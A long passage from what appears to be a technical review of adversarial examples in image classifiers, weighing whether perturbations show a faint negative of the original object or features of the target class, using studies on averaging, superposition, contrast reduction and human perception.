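The opposing view is that ordinary perturbations depict nothing, because they point almost entirely off the surface of natural images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes a network that separates two classes, such as cats and guacamole. According to the model, training first pulls the boundary where the network's answer changes close to the natural images, then makes shallow dimples in it so that the cats end up on one side and the guacamole on the other. The shortest way to change the answer is therefore to step off the surface of natural images and through the nearby boundary. Real pictures of guacamole are much further away, along the surface.

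This would explain why the perturbation doesn't look like guacamole. A random direction at right angles to the surface changes all the pixels slightly. With 150,528 pixel values and a length of 1, a typical entry would be about 0.003, positive or negative, and the difference image would look like static. By the same reasoning, a step in such a direction doesn't remove any part of the cat, the original class, although Shamir and colleagues discuss only the target.

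In their experiments, however, the perturbations lay partly along the surface. Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders to separate this part from the off-surface part. When an attack changed a handwritten 8 into a 2, the large off-surface part was hard to interpret, but the smaller part along the surface darkened the strokes that close the loops of the 8. When another attack changed a 9 into a 7, this part darkened the bottom of the ring. Both are partial negatives of the original digit, and both come from perturbations made with a single network. These small parts barely changed the class scores, though. For photographs, the paper mostly describes features of the new class, such as grass turning blue when a plane became a ship.

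The autoencoder may be responsible for some of this effect. If it has learned to represent digits as combinations of strokes, the part of any perturbation that it can represent will tend to look like strokes. Splitting random noise in the same way would show how much of the effect comes from the autoencoder. But noise seems unlikely to darken the strokes that distinguish one digit from another so often.

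Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of the argument for a simple network with one trainable layer of ReLU units, a fixed output layer and no bias terms. All the images lie in a flat subspace, so there are directions in which no image varies. Each training step changes a unit's weights by adding or subtracting multiples of training images. These changes stay within the subspace, so the weights in those directions keep their random initial values.

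These leftover weights make the network sensitive to changes that no natural image contains. The theorem states that, with high probability, the part of the gradient outside the subspace has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

where d is the number of pixel values, ℓ is the number of unused directions, m is the number of units and k is the number of active units. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 216 directions account for 95% of the variation in CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values. If the other 2,856 directions were completely unused and half the units were active, this part of the gradient would have a length of at least 0.48. Because it is a sum of random weights, it would look like static at any magnification.

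A second theorem shows that a perturbation made only from these leftover weights can change the network's answer, and that the same direction works for many images. The proof requires far more unused directions than units, so 2,856 unused directions would cover networks of at most eight units. The effect may well occur in much larger networks, but this theorem doesn't establish that. It also assumes that images lie exactly in a flat subspace, which real photographs don't.

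None of this rules out a hidden negative. Melamed and colleagues' network has no bias terms, so the scaling relation applies to it too. The random part of the gradient is at right angles to every natural image, so it makes the gradient longer without changing its inner product with the photograph. This brings the cosine closer to zero.

In the earlier example, the score was 10, the image length 200 and the gradient length 5. If the part of the gradient inside the subspace has a length of 0.5, the random part has a length of about 4.97, and the cosine with the photograph is −0.01. Averaging the gradients of 270 networks that share the inside part but started from different random weights shrinks the random part to about 0.30 and strengthens the cosine to −0.086. With no random part, the cosine would be −0.1. Real networks won't share all of the inside part, so the improvement should be smaller.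 Still, the example shows how averaging and adversarial training could reveal the same faint negative, the first by cancelling the random part and the second by shrinking it.

This explanation can be tested without adversarial training. Melamed and colleagues showed that starting from smaller random weights, or adding a penalty on large weights, can make the network less sensitive in the unused directions. If leftover randomness hides the object, perturbations from networks trained this way should show it more clearly.

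Randomness left over from the initial weights can't fully explain the perturbations, because a perturbation made for one network often fools another that started from different weights. Shamir and colleagues call this the main open problem for their model. Whatever such perturbations have in common must come from the training images, the design of the networks or the attack.

### Features that share directions

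Superposition is another possible reason why perturbations look like noise. Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers, and a feature such as fur or a wheel corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A layer can represent more features than it has numbers if their directions overlap, though activating one feature then slightly activates others. This does little harm on natural images, because few features are active at once. But an attack can activate many features whose small effects on another feature add up. If a feature has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 100 others, activating each of those by 0.1 raises its activation by 0.5.

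Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that perturbations look like noise because they alter many features that have nothing in common except that they overlap in the network's representation. Most of their evidence comes from a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 units. More superposition made the model more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

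Gorton and Lewis couldn't measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a layer's activity into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ResNet18 networks more accurately than that of an ordinary one, which they took as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, images altered by an iterative attack also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images. This fits their explanation of the noise, but they didn't examine what the perturbations depict.

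Stevinson and colleagues tested this more directly in vision transformers by adding a narrow layer before the output to force the directions of different classes to overlap. In one example, an attack that changed a truck into a car also pushed the image away from "horse" and towards "ship". On CIFAR-10, the overlap between class directions predicted such side effects with an average correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions. When it had ten, one for each class, the correlation was 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary.

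The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this test compares the attack's effects with overlap in the network's final layer and doesn't apply the theory to features recovered from earlier layers. The test also measures how a perturbation affects class scores, and a perturbation could lower the score for "horse" without containing anything a person would recognise as a horse.

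### What the accounts predict for a difference image

Stevinson and colleagues expect perturbations that exploit superposition to lie off the surface of natural images, because natural images don't activate features in such combinations. So for a single ordinary network, superposition and unconstrained directions both predict perturbations that look like much the same static. Averages distinguish the two explanations better.

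| Account | One ordinary network | Average over many networks | One adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | The same blend of class features for every photograph | A cleaner version of that blend | A smoother blend |
| Scores that scale with the image | A negative too faint to see | A clearer negative, if the rest cancels | A stronger negative |
| Unconstrained directions | Static | Less static, leaving whatever training has shaped | More natural-looking changes |
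| Superposition | Many faint, unrelated features | Unrelated features remain, if the networks overlap them in the same way | Fewer unrelated features |

The last entry for averages matters because Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar overlaps between classes. If an attack on a truck pushes the image away from "horse" in one network, it should do so in many others, and averaging won't remove the effect. Averaging should cancel leftover random weights, which differ between networks.

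Scaling combined with unconstrained directions most easily explains the findings of Menn and colleagues, since their averaged perturbations mostly showed the photographed object once the static had faded. Superposition may still account for part of what remained, such as the 7 that appeared in an average for a handwritten 1. But a 7 is an obvious alternative to a 1, so an attack could add a 7 for that reason alone. A better test would measure how an averaged perturbation for a truck affects the scores of unrelated classes on held-out networks. If superposition shapes the averages, those effects should persist as more networks are added.

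The predictions for adversarially trained networks are harder to use as evidence for a negative. Shamir and colleagues argue that adversarial training deepens the dimples in the boundary, so an attack has to go further off the surface of natural images. Moving along the surface then becomes relatively more effective, and they expect the resulting perturbations to look partly like the new class. A recognisable shape in such a perturbation could therefore be a feature that the attack added, and only its sign and details would show whether it came from the original object.

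## Does the visible trace cause the misclassification?

Menn and colleagues argue that the visible features in a perturbation are a key reason it fools networks, though they add that their experiments don't rule out other causes. Averaging makes perturbations both easier to recognise and better at fooling held-out networks. But averaging could have these two effects for separate reasons, so the visible features may not be what causes the misclassification.

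### How well averaged perturbations fool networks

An averaged perturbation is fainter than the perturbations that go into it, because they partly cancel. For a fair comparison, Menn and colleagues gave all perturbations the same strength before adding them to the photographs. They kept only the sign of each entry and multiplied it by 0.02:

V′ = 0.02 × sign(V)

Here V is the perturbation before rescaling. After rescaling, it raises or lowers every pixel value by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 brightness levels out of 255. Entries of 0.008 and 0.0001 both become 0.02. For a 224-by-224 colour image, every rescaled perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 7.8, so any difference in effect must come from the pattern of increases and decreases.

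Menn and colleagues added the rescaled perturbations to their 200 ImageNet photographs and tested four held-out networks. The table shows how many photographs each network still classified correctly. The single-network perturbations came from an attack on ResNet-50.

| Network | Clean photographs | Single-network BIM | Averaged BIM | Averaged Carlini-Wagner | Averaged DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
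| BN-Inception | 81.5% | 64.0% | 16.5% | 22.0% | 15.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.5% | 58.5% | 10.5% | 16.5% | 13.0% |
| VGG-16 | 79.0% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 20.5% | 17.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 18.5% | 14.0% |

The four networks classified an average of 81.8% of the clean photographs correctly. The averaged perturbations reduced this to 13.2% for BIM, 15.2% for DeepFool and 19.7% for Carlini-Wagner, while random changes of the same size had no real effect. The BIM perturbations made from ResNet-50 alone were much less effective on the other three networks, which still averaged 63.3%.

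These results show that averaging keeps, and even concentrates, something that fools many networks, but not that this is the visible negative. The object in an averaged perturbation stands out partly because its entries are larger than those in the background, and rescaling makes all entries the same size. Menn and colleagues measured recognition on the averages before rescaling, so it isn't known how well people would recognise the objects in the versions that fooled the networks.

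### Fooling a network without a readable trace

The ResNet-50 row is the best evidence that an attack on a particular network doesn't need a visible trace of the original object to cause misclassification. The single-network BIM perturbations reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.0%, although VGG-16 identified the original class from them no better than chance. The single-network Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool perturbations reduced it to 7.0% and 4.5% respectively. For all three attacks, the averaged perturbations were easier to recognise but fooled ResNet-50 less often.

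Even if a single-network perturbation contains a copy of the original class too faint to see, that copy is unlikely to cause the misclassification, given the earlier estimate of what networks share. If the gradients of different networks have an average cosine of 0.02, the part they share has about 14% of each gradient's length. Suppose a perturbation points directly against one network's gradient and the class score changes linearly. The shared part then causes only 2% of the fall in that network's score, and the part specific to that network causes the rest, because each part's contribution is proportional to the square of its length.

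On a different network, the network-specific part of the perturbation has almost no effect, so the perturbation keeps only 2% of its strength. Averaging perturbations from 270 networks and rescaling the result to the original length increases this to about 13% on a held-out network, but the averaged perturbation is still far less effective than a direct attack.

Even 13% may be enough, because the rescaled perturbations are large. If a typical photograph has a length of 200, as estimated earlier, the 0.19% of that length that DeepFool needed on GoogLeNet is about 0.4. A rescaled perturbation has a length of 7.8, and 13% of that is about 1.0, which is more than 0.4, while 2% is less than 0.2. This rough calculation would explain why averaged perturbations fool most held-out networks and single-network ones usually don't.

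The shared part therefore matters mainly for transfer, in which a perturbation made with one network fools another. Menn and colleagues similarly suggest that different networks rely on some of the same features as people, such as the shape of a shark, so an attack that alters these features in one network will often affect others. The calculation supports the idea of a shared part but doesn't show what it looks like. Some of it could be fine texture that people don't notice.

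One test would be to check whether the averaged perturbations that people recognised most easily also fooled the most networks. Menn and colleagues collected both results for the same 200 photographs, but reported only the overall averages. Comparing the three attacks doesn't help much, because VGG-16 recognised 38% of the averaged perturbations for both Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, yet the DeepFool ones fooled it slightly more often.

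### Object and background

Menn and colleagues tried to isolate the visible features by splitting each averaged perturbation in two. They used ImageNet-S, a dataset that marks which pixels belong to the labelled object, to make one version with the perturbation only on the object and another with it only on the background. They again changed each remaining pixel value by 0.02. The ranges in the table cover the three attacks.

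| Part of the averaged perturbation added | Average accuracy of the four networks |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| Background only | 60.6% to 69.0% |
| Object only | 32.2% to 37.0% |
| Whole perturbation | 13.2% to 19.7% |

The part of the perturbation over the object had far more effect than the part over the background, although it was smaller. The objects covered about 45% of the image, or 0.83 times the area of the backgrounds, so the object part also had a slightly shorter Euclidean length.

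Menn and colleagues repeated the test with changes from 0.01 to 0.1. In the version that averaged perturbations without noisy copies, the object part reduced accuracy to as little as 11.3% at the largest size. The effect of the background part levelled off, with accuracy at 65.0% to 69.8% for changes of 0.02 and still at 61.4% to 66.9% for changes of 0.1. Evidently, the networks could still classify most images correctly despite a lot of interference around an unaltered object.

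The results for larger changes are harder to interpret. A change of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels, and random noise that strong might cause errors by itself if it covered the object. Menn and colleagues tested random noise only at 0.02, so comparisons at that size are more reliable.

But even at 0.02, the test shows only that the location of the changes matters. Menn and colleagues found it hard to define human-identifiable features precisely, so they counted everything inside the object's outline. For a shark, this includes the static on its flank as well as the outline of its fin. A network that recognises sharks mainly from the shark itself will be more sensitive to changes there, whatever those changes depict. An attack that produced only static fitted to the network could therefore give the same result.

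The background part also lowered the networks' accuracy, by between 13 and 21 percentage points, while random noise over the whole image did not lower it at all. The halos that Menn and Lee saw around objects would fall partly outside the outline, and networks may also use the surroundings, such as the water around a shark.

Another result suggests that how clearly the object shows in a perturbation is not closely related to how much it lowers accuracy. When Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations without noisy copies, the objects looked less distinct, but the object part still reduced accuracy to between 32.9% and 39.2%, almost as low as before.

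The missing control is a perturbation that covers the same region but has its content scrambled. Researchers could cut the part over the shark into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and shuffle them. This would keep the location, the strength and most of the fine texture, but break up the shape of the fin. If accuracy stayed near 35%, the visible shape would be unimportant. Shuffling individual pixels would be less useful because it would also destroy the fine texture, leaving something like random noise.

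If shuffled blocks failed to fool the networks, the reason could be that the shape matters or that the texture works only when it lines up with details in the photograph. A second test could keep the perturbation in place and use a blur to separate its coarse pattern from its fine one. Researchers would rescale both patterns to the same Euclidean length and add each to the photograph separately. They would also have to check which pattern people recognised, because the fine one might still look like a line drawing of the shark.

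Menn and Lee made a simpler attempt to separate the object from the noise. They set every value in an averaged perturbation to zero if its size was below that perturbation's average. The remaining perturbation still made ResNet-50 classify a wallet as a mailbag. They gave examples but no accuracy figures.

This is weak evidence that the visible features cause the misclassification, because removing the small values from an ordinary noisy perturbation would hardly weaken it either. If the values follow a bell curve, about 57% of them are smaller than average in magnitude, but these account for only about 11% of the perturbation's squared length.

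### Removing the perturbation square by square

Xu and colleagues, who restored the original pixels in one small square at a time, tested much smaller regions. For each square of 13 × 13 pixels, they calculated how much the perturbation had suppressed the original class and promoted the target class:

suppressionᵢ = Z₀(x′ − dᵢ) − Z₀(x′)

promotionᵢ = Zₜ(x′) − Zₜ(x′ − dᵢ)

In these formulas, x′ is the adversarial image and dᵢ is the part of the perturbation in square i. Z₀ is the class score of the original class, and Zₜ is that of the target class. If either result is zero or negative, a small positive number replaces it. The square's total effect is the sum of the two, and their balance is the ratio

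rᵢ = log₂(promotionᵢ / suppressionᵢ)

Suppose an adversarial image scores 6 for "Japanese spaniel" and 11 for "bullfrog". Restoring a square on the dog's face changes these scores to 6.8 and 10.9, so the suppression is 0.8, the promotion is 0.1, and the ratio is log₂(0.1/0.8), or −3. Restoring another square instead changes the scores to 6.1 and 10.7, which gives a ratio of log₂(0.3/0.1), or about 1.6. By the cutoffs of −1 and 1 described earlier, the square on the face mainly suppresses "Japanese spaniel", and the other mainly promotes "bullfrog".

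Xu and colleagues analysed 5,000 adversarial examples from four targeted attacks on two ImageNet networks. The attacks were an iterative sign attack like BIM, Carlini-Wagner, and two that favour leaving many pixels unchanged, EAD and Str-attack. For all except the sign attack, the squares of the image with the strongest perturbation tended to have the most effect. The sign attack changes nearly every pixel, so a strong patch in its difference image is a poorer guide to which areas have the most effect.

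They also compared the perturbations with class activation maps, which show the regions of an image that contribute most to a class score. They marked the 30% of the image with the highest values in each map and calculated

overlap = ‖B ∘ d‖₂ / ‖d‖₂

where B is 1 in the marked region and 0 elsewhere, and B ∘ d is the perturbation with everything outside that region removed. The overlap would be 1 if the whole perturbation lay in the marked region. An evenly spread perturbation would score √0.3, or about 0.55, so a score has to be well above 0.55 to show that an attack concentrates on the region. Str-attack had the highest overlap and the sign attack the lowest.

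In the examples Xu and colleagues displayed, the squares that suppressed the original class mostly lay in the region the map marked for that class. The squares that promoted the target class lay in the target's region. One photograph contained both a hamster and a cup, and an attack that changed the label from "hamster" to "cup" suppressed the hamster and promoted the cup. Where the two regions overlapped, many squares did both.

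This is better evidence than the split into object and background, because it links particular parts of the perturbation to particular changes in the class scores. It also shows that weakening the original class is only part of how a targeted attack works. When Xu and colleagues restricted a "flatworm"-to-"knot" attack to the region most important for "flatworm", the attack needed much larger changes, and the largest distortion in any square rose from 0.25 to 1.2. An untargeted attack might need smaller changes within such a region, since it can succeed with any wrong class.

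Much of an ordinary perturbation also turned out to be unnecessary. Xu and colleagues dropped the least effective squares, which together accounted for up to 30% of the total effect, and repeated the attacks on the remaining squares. For Carlini-Wagner on a ResNet network, the average number of altered values fell from 268,117 to 21,103, or about 8% of the original. The perturbation's Euclidean length rose by only 4%, and the attack still succeeded every time. A difference image of the original attack would therefore show mostly unnecessary changes, and even a clear outline might lie in pixels that contribute little to the misclassification.

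The method has two limits. If either of two squares is enough to cause the misclassification, restoring only one will change little, and both will seem unimportant. Restoring a square also removes everything the attack added there, including any visible feature and any fine texture, so the method can't separate their effects on the score. Replacing the perturbation in each square with a scrambled version of itself would help to separate them.

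### Subtracting a literal copy of the picture

If a negative of the photograph is what fools a network, then subtracting a faint copy of the photograph should be an effective attack. This is what contrast reduction does. *Foolbox* (2017), which describes a software library for testing networks, includes it as a standard attack and searches for the smallest reduction that fools the network. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives a formula under which the perturbation is

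d = ε(m − x)

where m is mid-grey, halfway between the lowest and highest pixel values in the dataset. This is an exact negative of the photograph around mid-grey, whatever the network has learned. If ε is 0.5, the picture keeps half its contrast, and if ε is 1 it becomes a grey rectangle.

In *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019) used an equivalent formula to test 13 networks on ImageNet's validation photographs. The table shows the accuracy of three of them and how much each contrast level changes a black or white pixel.

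| Contrast kept | Change to a black or white pixel, in brightness levels | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 74% | 70% | 77% |
| 50% | 64 | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 15% | 108 | 40% | 53% | 74% |
| 5% | 121 | 7% | 15% | 49% |
| 1% | 126 | 0% | 1% | 0% |

All 13 networks kept their full accuracy at 75% contrast. If each pixel value can change by at most 0.02, as in Menn and colleagues' tests, contrast can only fall to 96%, which should have almost no effect. To reduce ResNet-50's performance as much as the averaged perturbations did, contrast would have to fall to between 15% and 5%. Black and white pixels would then change by more than 108 levels, over 20 times the limit.

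Most pixels are neither black nor white, so they would change less. With the earlier rounded figures for natural photographs, a typical change at 15% contrast is about 52 levels, still ten times as large as the changes Menn and colleagues made. The two studies used different photographs and possibly different versions of ResNet-50, but those differences can't account for such a large gap.

*How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?* (2018) reports that Inception-v3 and three VGG networks kept most of their accuracy down to 40% contrast, while ResNet-50, ResNet-101, GoogLeNet and AlexNet lost accuracy faster. But even these more sensitive networks tolerate far larger changes from contrast reduction than from an optimised attack.

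People also misclassify images when the contrast is low enough. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet sorted full-contrast images into 16 categories with about 91% to 94% accuracy. At 1% contrast, people and GoogLeNet were close to the 6.25% expected from guessing, and VGG-16 reached 17.5%. Contrast reduction therefore causes errors mainly by removing information that people also need, whereas an ordinary adversarial example remains easy for people to recognise.

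An attacker can also adjust an image's contrast to fool a network. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) multiplied all the pixel values by one factor and used the gradient to find the most damaging factor within a permitted range. This attack can adjust only one number, whereas an ordinary gradient attack can adjust every pixel value separately.

A literal negative of the photograph is therefore a very weak attack. This agrees with the scaling argument, which implied that fading the whole photograph lowers a class score inefficiently. The averaged perturbations must get most of their strength from something more specific than a general resemblance to the photograph.

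A more selective negative could still cause the misclassification. Contrast reduction fades the object and the background equally, and a network may compensate by comparing different parts of the image. An averaged perturbation might fade only the features that identify a shark and leave the water unchanged. The closest published test is probably Warnecke and Rieck's attack, which subtracted a drawing of the photograph's edges and did about as well as random noise. But their edge detector also drew edges unrelated to the class.

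A fairer test would add a faint negative of the object by reducing the contrast only inside its outline, with no pixel value changing by more than 0.02. Researchers could also rescale this negative in the same way as the averaged perturbations, so that every value on the object changed by exactly 0.02. If the negative fooled held-out networks about as often as the object part of an averaged perturbation, it would be enough to explain the errors. If it fooled them no more often than random noise, something else in the averaged perturbations would have to be causing the errors.

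Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner's work suggests another test. They briefly continued training five of the networks on images with random contrast, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy at 5% contrast from 7% to 71% without lowering its accuracy at full contrast. If averaged perturbations fool networks by lowering the contrast of important features, they should fool the retrained ResNet-50 less often than the original. If they fooled both equally often, the negative would more likely be a by-product of the attack.

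## Do targeted perturbations show the new class instead?

A targeted attack has to make the model predict one chosen class, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. It can do this by lowering the original class's score, raising the target class's score, or both. The perturbation might therefore show a negative of the original object (the masking effect), features of the target (the generation effect), or a mixture.

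### Removing one class and adding another

A common targeted attack lowers the loss for the target class. Each step pushes the target's score up with a weight of 1 − p, where p is the network's current probability for the target. It pushes every other class's score down with a weight equal to that class's probability. The table gives invented figures for an attack that turns a Siamese cat into a tiger.

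| Stage of the attack | Probability of "Siamese cat" | Probability of "tiger" | Weight on "Siamese cat" | Weight on "tiger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95% | 0.1% | −0.95 | +0.999 |
| Halfway | 50% | 45% | −0.50 | +0.55 |
| After the label has changed | 2% | 95% | −0.02 | +0.05 |

For most of the attack, the two weights are almost equal in size. If the gradient of each class score looks like an object of that class, the perturbation should contain a negative of the cat and a positive of the tiger at similar strength. Lyu and colleagues also had to make this assumption about gradients for digits. The predicted mix agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that targeted attacks suppress the original class and promote the target.

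Features that the two classes share will mostly be missing from the perturbation. Suppose pointed ears raise both scores equally. At the start of the attack, the ears have a net weight of 0.999 − 0.95, or about 0.05, so the attack leaves them nearly unchanged. Stripes raise only the tiger's score, so they have a weight of 0.999. The perturbation would then show what distinguishes a tiger from a Siamese cat, and a viewer who expected a whole tiger might not recognise it.

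A car and a snake have little in common, so less should cancel. The perturbation should contain more of both objects, with the car in negative and the snake in positive.

### Averaged targeted perturbations

Menn and colleagues illustrated the generation effect with two targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks, averaged over many networks and noisy copies as before. One attack turned a Siamese cat into a tiger. The cat's fur and blue eyes turned orange, and its stripes became more pronounced. The other turned a hen into a cock. The hen's crest grew larger and redder, a green patch appeared below its head, and its feathers became more brightly coloured. These changes were clearer in the averaged versions than in the single-network ones.

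Some of these changes could also come from masking. Orange is roughly the opposite of blue, so a strong enough negative of a blue eye would push it towards orange. The fur is better evidence, because a negative of cream-coloured fur would be darker and slightly bluish. The hen's red crest is better still, because a negative would have made it paler. The attack made the crest redder and extended it, so it must have added something that the photograph didn't contain.

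Both examples include the original photograph, so, like the exaggerated digits, they can't show whether a viewer would recognise the target from the perturbation alone. Menn and colleagues did not test whether people could name the target class from these pictures or from difference images.

They also chose pairs of similar classes, which differed from the classes in their untargeted experiments, and explained that very different pairs, such as a car and a snake, gave inconclusive results. A cock's crest can go in only one place, but there are many ways to add a snake to a picture of a car, so each network's perturbation contains different features, which tend to cancel in the average.

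In the earlier illustration of averaging, a copy with a strength of 1 was about as strong as the noise left after averaging 2,700 independent perturbations. If each network added a snake in one of nine equally likely places, the average would contain nine snakes, each with a strength of only 0.11, and the noise would hide them.

This explains why the snake disappears but not why the car should. The car is in the same place for every network, and the attack has to lower its score in each of them, so the car's negative should remain after averaging, as it does in an untargeted attack. Menn and colleagues did not report whether it did. It would have been hard to notice in their display, because a faint negative added to a photograph of a car only makes the car look slightly faded. Displaying the averaged car-to-snake perturbation by itself would be an easy way to check.

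An attack can also produce a single arrangement for several networks by adjusting one perturbation against all of them together. Liu and colleagues used attacks of this kind, and their perturbations looked more meaningful as they added networks. Their target classes were not limited to those similar to the original.

The generation effect can also appear in untargeted attacks, which produced the blurred 4 and the clear 7 in the averaged perturbations for a handwritten 1. Digits suit this effect for the same reason crests do. Turning a 1 into a 7 requires a bar at the top, and there are few places to put it. The 100 networks also shared one design, which probably made them more likely to choose the same wrong digit.

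### Do people respond to the target class?

If a perturbation contains features of the target class, it might influence people as well as networks. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with perturbations designed to fool ten ImageNet networks at once. They added a layer to the front of each network that, like the human retina, blurred the image more towards its edges, so the attack couldn't rely on fine detail that people couldn't see.

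The researchers used photographs from three pairs of classes: dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each perturbation pushed a photograph towards the other class in its pair and changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, enough for people to notice. The researchers first compressed the photographs' pixel values to between 40 and 215 so that no perturbed pixel needed clipping.

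Thirty-eight people took part. They saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns, and pressed a button to choose one of the two classes. Such brief viewing causes mistakes even on clean photographs, which makes small effects easier to measure. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept its strength and texture but broke its alignment with the photograph. The table, based on counts in Elsayed and colleagues' supplement, shows how many people did worse on the adversarial images.

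| Pair of classes | People tested | Less accurate than on clean photographs | Less accurate than with the upside-down perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cats | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

These results could come from masking alone. If a perturbation makes a cat less recognisable, people who can answer only "cat" or "dog" will choose "dog" more often, even if the image contains nothing dog-like. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added a condition in which both answers were wrong. For example, they might perturb a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog" and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. Masking the aeroplane gives people no reason to prefer either answer, but they still chose the target class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. This is the better evidence for generation, though the perturbations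 were slightly stronger, at up to 40 levels, and the bias was significant only among faster responses.

Elsayed and colleagues also looked at how combining networks affected one photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog. The adversarial image looked much less like a dog when they used fewer networks or removed the retina layer. They judged this by eye, on a picture they hadn't used in the experiment, but the result is consistent with the clearer tiger and cock features in the averaged perturbations.

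A later Google DeepMind study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), removed the time limit and used weaker perturbations. Its first experiment, though, used brief viewing, with the same design and participant numbers as the 2018 study and probably the same data. People's error rate was higher with the adversarial perturbation than with the upside-down one (95% confidence interval for the difference, 4 to 9 percentage points).

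In the next three experiments, people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked and had to choose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions contained the same object, so the object couldn't determine the answer. The perturbations changed pixel values by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far people's choices exceeded the 50% expected from guessing.

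| Example | The two versions | People | Choices above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cat is more cat-like? | One pushed towards "cat", one away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Which non-cat is more cat-like? | One pushed towards "cat", one with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Which omelette is more cat-like? | One pushed towards "cat", one towards another class | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

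Veerabadran and colleagues pointed out a weakness in each design. A perturbation could make a cat more cat-like by sharpening the photograph, which would be the reverse of masking. A mirrored perturbation might be less noticeable than the original, so people could have chosen the version that looked more distorted, although a control experiment suggested that they didn't. The third design avoids both problems because people saw the same pair of images under two different questions, and their answers changed with the question. But asking which omelette looks more like a cat is odd, and people may interpret the question in different ways.

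Together, the experiments are good evidence that people can detect something related to the target class in targeted perturbations, but the effect is small. In the third experiment, when the limit was 2 levels, people chose the expected version 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

### Influencing a choice is not the same as being recognisable

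Suppose a viewer either detects the target class and answers correctly, or detects nothing and guesses between the two versions. This viewer would score 52% by detecting the target on only 4% of trials, because guessing on the other 96% adds 48 points. By the same reasoning, the viewers who chose among 20 classes and correctly named 80.7% of the averaged untargeted perturbations must have recognised about 80% of them.

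The tasks also differ, because participants in these experiments saw perturbations only on top of photographs, where a perturbation could work by altering what was already there. It might make an omelette more cat-like by darkening two bumps until they resembled ears, but on a grey background the same perturbation would be two dark smudges.

People may also respond to features they couldn't describe. Slightly more furry texture could make an image marginally more cat-like without leading anyone to say "cat". A direct test of recognition would show people only the perturbation and ask them to name the target, with both the original class and the target among the possible answers, but none of these studies did this.

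Studies of other adversarial images conflict on how well people would recognise the new class. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could anticipate how a machine would label many kinds of adversarial image, including some that looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement between people and machines varied greatly across participants and images, and that participants did little better than guessing when the other answers also fitted the image. People seldom agreed with the machine's label even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label. People therefore can't be relied on to recognise a class in a pattern just because networks assign it that class.

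### One perturbation for many photographs

A universal perturbation has to work on many different photographs, so it can't depend on a negative of any one object. If it is also targeted, the obvious way to succeed is to add features of the target. Targeted universal perturbations are therefore a cleaner test of the generation effect than a change from one cat to another.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, examined whether the photograph or the perturbation has more influence on a network. They compared the network's class scores for the combined image with its scores for the photograph alone and for the perturbation alone. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two lists of scores rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites.

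The table shows how this works for an invented network with four classes.

| Input | Dog | Cat | Car | Ship | Correlation with the combined scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.38 |
| Perturbation aimed at "ship" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.99 |
| Both together | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

Here the perturbation almost completely determines the scores, although the photograph is far more visible to a person. Zhang, Benz and colleagues concluded that universal perturbations contain the dominant features and that photographs act like noise added to them. They also made targeted universal perturbations using unrelated images instead of the network's training data.

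This shows that a network can detect the target class in the perturbation, but a correlation between class scores doesn't show what people see. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) addressed that question more directly in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They found that targeted universal perturbations have two properties that match human perception better and that ordinary targeted perturbations lack. Their effect is concentrated in small regions with recognisable content, and they still work when shifted to another position.

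An ordinary perturbation only has to work on one photograph, so it can exploit the exact pixel values around every edge and patch of texture. Those details change from one photograph to the next, so a universal perturbation needs a pattern that the network will recognise against almost any background. Such a pattern is more likely to resemble part of an object.

In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) deliberately brought out features of a target class by accumulating and refining perturbations over many images until those features became visible. This worked for networks without adversarial training, where ordinary perturbations look like noise.

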